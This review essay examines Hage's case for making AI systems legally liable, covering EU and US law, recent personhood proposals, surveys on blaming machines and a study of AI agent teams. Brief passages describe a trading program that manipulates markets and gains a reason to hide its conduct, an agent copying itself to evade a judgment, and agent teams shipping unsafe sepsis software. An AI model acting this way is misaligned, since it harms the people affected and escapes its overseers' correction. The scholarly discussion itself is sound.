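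Otherwise the reason for making the robot liable as well would have to come from Hage's purposes, especially influencing a machine that takes its possible liability into account. Bryson rejects this in a 2018 blog post. She thinks the law works mainly by penalizing wrongdoing, and that no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system in the way that losing social status or years of life matters to a human. She would punish whoever decided to let the system operate autonomously, using records of its training and decisions as evidence. Bryson may well be right that a machine cannot dread prison, but Hage's first purpose would still be served if the delivery robot rode more carefully because it could lose its fund, whether or not it minded losing the money.

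### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union never created electronic persons. By 2020 the Parliament was asking for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the legislation that followed. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims. It would have let courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

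In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. A parliamentary committee called the directive premature and unnecessary that May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October.

A new Product Liability Directive did become law in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. It makes producers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to govern earlier ones. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive would help some victims of learning machines, but probably not the executive in Matthias's elevator,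 because it does not cover purely financial losses. National law still governs claims against a careless operator.

Two US states have gone further and banned AI personhood. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces the history of both statutes. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar list of entities. The sponsors were mainly worried about rights for animals and nature, not about companies using robots to escape accountability. Idaho's sponsor mentioned robots once, when she told a committee about a planned Texas brothel that would supposedly give its robots workers' rights.

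Whether these statutes would block machine liability depends on what "personhood" means. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so a machine that owed damages would be one. Under the rival bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of rights and duties, so liability for damages alone might not be enough to make a machine a person.

Both states still recognise corporations as persons, which may leave a way around the ban. Chesterman describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's idea that someone could set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign. Chesterman considers this a somewhat tortured reading of American company law, but if courts accepted it, ordinary company law might shield the founder from liability.

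### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The objection that machine liability could shield people from accountability is still prominent in recent work. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most states could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm.

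Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto are more favourable to machine liability. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), they treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can separate and assign as needed. They focus on AI agents with no identifiable owner. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, for example, could keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human left to shield, so the usual objection that machine liability shields people has much less force. They also point out that owners may already escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agents did.

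Leibo and colleagues compare ownerless AI agents to ships, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), however, in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret such a case as giving the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, not as holding the ship responsible. If they are right, the comparison supports letting courts seize an ownerless agent's money, but courts could do that without making the agent a legal person.

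For agents that do have owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner provided so that a slave could do business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. If lawmakers kept the Roman limit and the fund held 20,000 euros, the injured cyclist would again bear 80,000 euros of the damage, so the fund would protect the operator at her expense.

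An AI agent might also evade a judgment by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to avoid its debts. Leibo and colleagues would counter this with compulsory registration, lasting identities and records of which agent created which. But people can also hide their ownership. If victims could claim only against an ownerless agent's own funds, its creator would have a reason to become untraceable while still collecting the profits. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by keeping the creator fully liable if anyone later identified her.

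## Whether machine liability would work, and how later authors cite Hage

A law that made machines liable might achieve nothing, even if it let nobody escape accountability. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, who respond to Hage directly in the same special issue, expect that such a law would have no real effect in practice.

### Law in books and law in action

Brożek and Jakubiec begin by agreeing with Hage in rejecting restrictivism, their name for the view that machines can never be legally responsible because they lack something essential, such as free will or consciousness. They find Hage's attack on this view particularly clear and persuasive. They add that in ordinary life people assume, without testing, that a person has real intentions until they learn, for example, that somebody forced her to act.

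Brożek and Jakubiec also reject permissivism, the view that legislators may hold anything responsible, even a stone or a comet. Hage limits this freedom only by asking whether the consequences would be good. Brożek and Jakubiec think a law must also make sense to the people who live under it. People understand one another through folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, and many legal concepts come from it.

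They illustrate this with an imaginary country where the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election and removes every reference to the mind from its laws. A person commits an offence if the blood pressure in certain parts of her brain is raised. The rule on self-defence is replaced by one that excuses anyone with a raised level of the hormone oxytocin. Nobody could follow such a law, even if the science behind it were flawless. It would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", the rules that courts actually enforce.

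The example shows that the law needs concepts people understand, but machine liability would not abolish any of them. A rule that a delivery robot's fund must pay an injured cyclist is easy to follow, even for someone who thinks the robot did nothing wrong. Brożek and Jakubiec give tax law as an example of law that is hard to understand, but states still enforce it.

They also have to explain why courts can hold companies liable, since companies have no minds either. Like Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, they point out that a human always stands behind a company. If a patient catches an infection in hospital, it may be impossible to find out who was careless, but the hospital acted through its staff and has more money than any of them. Even so, they say, Germany does not prosecute companies at all, and France and Poland do so only if someone can identify the individual who committed the act.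 Company liability is a "prosthesis" that helps the law do justice more efficiently. The acts of an autonomous machine do not lead back to a human as directly, so people would have to see the machine itself as the actor.

Brożek and Jakubiec admit that the practical reasons for holding machines liable would be much like those for holding companies liable. If treating a hospital as liable is a fiction that works, treating a robot as liable might work too, as long as victims receive their compensation.

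### Mr Y

Brożek and Jakubiec ask readers to imagine meeting Mr Y. He is intelligent and likeable, helps his friends, and keeps his dignity when his hot-headed employer mistreats him. His friends feel sorry for him. Later they learn that he is an android whose algorithms read faces, calculate the right response and imitate pain or sorrow. He is also far better at chess than any of them, but never shows it.

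Brożek and Jakubiec think most people would now treat Mr Y differently. People would have no reason to sympathise with him, since he does not feel pain, or to be grateful for his help, since he sacrificed nothing to give it. In their view he is no more to blame for what he does than a falling stone is for injuring a passer-by. Other machines resemble people even less, so the public would be unlikely to accept them as legal agents.

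Brożek and Jakubiec acknowledge that people readily see intentions where there are none. In 1944, Heider and Simmel found that people spontaneously interpreted the movements of simple geometrical shapes as intentional. But Brożek and Jakubiec doubt that anyone does this systematically, and they cite research suggesting that as children grow older, they see robots as less alive. They also accept that folk psychology may change one day. They only describe how people think at present, whereas Sparrow sets a condition that a machine must meet before it deserves blame.

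The story is more convincing about sympathy than about liability. If Mr Y had cheated his friends out of their savings, someone might stop feeling sorry for him and still want him held liable. His friends also learn at the same time that he is a machine and that he feels nothing, so it is hard to tell which fact matters.

In a brief reply, Waltermann agrees that popular intuitions are relevant, but thinks nobody yet knows whether they would make machine liability ineffective. In a footnote she guesses that it could work. One reason is that people quickly take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating a thing as if it had beliefs and aims. Another is that the law influences how people see the world, so a rule that seems odd at first may come to seem normal.

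Hage is closer to Brożek and Jakubiec on this point than their article suggests. Their examples of the consequences he has in mind leave out popular satisfaction, which he doubted machine liability would achieve.

### Surveys on blaming and punishing machines

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under supervision or on its own. Participants then rated the agent's responsibility and awareness, and how much they wanted to punish it, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average ratings were:

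| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People therefore wanted to punish machines less than humans, but still considerably, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing. Some participants gave the machines no punishment.

Before reading the story, participants in the machine groups also rated what punishing a machine would achieve, on a five-point scale centred on zero. On average, they did not think it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but they thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96). Lima and colleagues found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

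These answers support Hage's conclusion better than his reason for it. Many participants wanted to punish machines, which seems to conflict with his belief that most people see nothing to punish. But they did not expect the punishment to serve retribution, so they might get little satisfaction from it, as he predicted. The survey did not test this prediction directly, because it measured what people expect from punishment, not how they feel after a court imposes it. The opposition to machine assets gives Brożek and Jakubiec some support, since a law that makes machines pay would need the public to accept that machines can have money.

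Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies involved with the machine, such as its supervisor and manufacturer. Lima and colleagues conclude that some form of shared liability would fit public opinion best.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example of the weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers. They analysed answers from 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs the surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

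Participants found the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, and the difference was largest in Germany. The machine's average rating was still above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan. In all three countries, participants held General Smith more responsible if he had sent the machine. They assigned the pilot and general about the same combined responsibility in both versions.

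Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants did not. They also knew from the start that EMEX2 was a machine, which counts against the prediction about Mr Y, although rating a character in a short story is different from accepting a law. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility separately, so participants are less likely to have meant only that the machine caused the deaths.

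The study also weakens Hage's assumption about what people believe, at least for serious crimes. But Kneer and Christen did not ask whether anyone wanted to punish EMEX2 or would be satisfied to see it punished, so Hage's guess about satisfaction may still be right. They cite some earlier experiments in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans, and others in which people blamed the systems as much or more.

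Even if punishing machines did satisfy people, that might be a poor reason to do it. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that when a robot has caused harm and no one is clearly to blame, the desire for retribution cannot justify retributive punishment. He thinks people should take moral responsibility for this desire, which he compares to implicit biases. Hage accepts that the satisfaction rests on a mistake but still counts it as a benefit. As a kind of utilitarian, he can do so consistently, though lawmakers might do better to correct the mistake than to satisfy the desire.

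### Sanctions as costs

For Hage, the other main purpose of liability is to influence behaviour, including that of machines that can take their own liability into account. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) describe how such a machine could work.

Nerantzi and Sartor define a hard AI crime as an act that a machine commits intentionally and that would be a crime if a human did it, but for which no human meets the conditions of criminal responsibility. Their example is a trading program with the goal of maximising profit, which discovers that it can make more money by spoofing, or placing large orders that it intends to cancel. Its makers did not intend this and could not reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor think such a program can have intentions in the legal sense, because it chooses spoofing as a means to its goal. But they do not think anyone can properly blame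 it, because it cannot respond to moral reasons.

They propose to deter it instead. They call this kind of program a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. It multiplies the estimated value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A sanction lowers the expected value of the action it punishes.

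Suppose that honest trading is worth 2 units to the program and manipulation is worth 10, minus a reputational loss of 2 if the authorities detect it. The chance of detection is 20%. The expected value of manipulation is then

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the program manipulates the market. If lawmakers add a sanction of 100 units, the expected value becomes

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4,

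and the program trades honestly.

If *p* is the probability of detection and *S* is the sanction, manipulation has an expected value of 10 − *p*(2 + *S*). Honest trading is better whenever *p*(2 + *S*) is greater than 8. At a 20% chance of detection, any sanction above 38 is enough. But if the program could reduce that chance to 5%, the sanction would have to exceed 158, and a sanction of 100 would no longer deter it. A program that responds to sanctions in this way therefore also has a reason to hide what it does.

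Nerantzi and Sartor come close to Hage's view of machines but disagree with him about people. They want a separate system for machines and would keep the culpability requirement for humans, partly because people have moral rights that forbid using them merely to deter others. They write that no one today seriously suggests justifying the punishment of humans by its consequences alone, though Hage seems to do so.

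It is also unclear why the machine itself would have to be liable. Nerantzi and Sartor's calculation uses the purely self-interested version of the program, which considers only its user's interests. The sanction deters the program because the user would be worse off, and a fine on the user would deter it in the same way. Nerantzi and Sartor would object to convicting an innocent user of a crime, but a financial penalty outside criminal law might avoid this problem.

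Programmers could also build a machine that treats the law as a command, without weighing the sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is feasible, but see a technical advantage in using one mechanism for both profit and compliance. But a program that treats sanctions as prices will break the law if the profit is high enough. They suggest that this could serve as an imperfect substitute for legal defences such as necessity. That seems doubtful in their own example, since a very large trading profit is not an emergency.

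Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that punishment can work on AI agents at all. If the authorities punish a single instance of a model, its user can open a new chat or account and commit the same crime again. If they punish the whole model, they also punish instances that did nothing wrong. This is a serious problem for penalties such as a ban on one agent, but less so for penalties that take money from the user, who can't recover it by opening a new account. Krook also suggests that, before giving agents access, platforms could make them identify themselves and their owners, and perhaps read about how earlier agents were punished. The reading requirement resembles Hage's idea that sophisticated machines might learn from what happens to other machines.

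Others who take deterrence seriously still prefer to punish people. Researchers on the *AI crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law want to build a mechanism for legal compliance into AI agents, but would punish only the humans who fail to include one or who delegate carelessly. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that, in theory, punishing AI could deter crime and express condemnation, but concludes that the drawbacks would be too great and the legal changes too radical. It recommends modest changes to the criminal law for humans, possibly with wider civil liability. Hage asks for this kind of comparison, and here the result is an argument against machine liability in criminal law.

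### How AI agents respond to responsibility

The trading program in this calculation has an explicit measure of value. Many current AI agents run on large language models, which have no such built-in measure, so only experiments can show whether the prospect of liability would change what they do.

In a related study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

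Teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tended to stay within their own part of the work, tested the complete software less often, and were less likely to fix problems they had found.

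The researchers then had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This increased the share of cases that teams caught by about 26 percentage points on average across the five models, to roughly the same level as single agents. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with single agents. The safety lead helped less on a second task, in which the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. It raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points, and results varied between models.

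The experiment shows that giving an AI agent what Hart called role-responsibility can change what it does, at least with Claude models and on some tasks. The experiment does not test legal liability, because no agent stood to lose anything if its software missed a case. A closer test of Hage's idea would compare agents that could lose money from their own account after causing harm with agents that were only told to be careful.

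### Who cites Hage's article

Few works appear to discuss Hage's 2017 article substantively. Brożek and Jakubiec engage with it directly; they adopt his argument against restrictivism but dispute the rest.

Waltermann's article is closer to Hage's in content. Like him, she denies that there is any "real" agency for the law to match, and she supports this with psychological research. In one experiment, people believed they had chosen which finger to move when magnetic stimulation of the brain had caused the movement. She does not cite the 2017 article, but she cites a chapter by Hage on legal interpretation and the chapter on retribution that they wrote together. She also discusses Brożek and Jakubiec, who summarise his argument. A search limited to citations of the 2017 article would therefore miss a work that defends much the same position.

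Neither survey cites Hage, although both bear on his guess about public satisfaction. Both cite Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher. Lima and colleagues also cite the paper by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant from the same special issue as Hage's, and they cite a later article by Brożek and Janik for the concern that machine liability might remain law in books.
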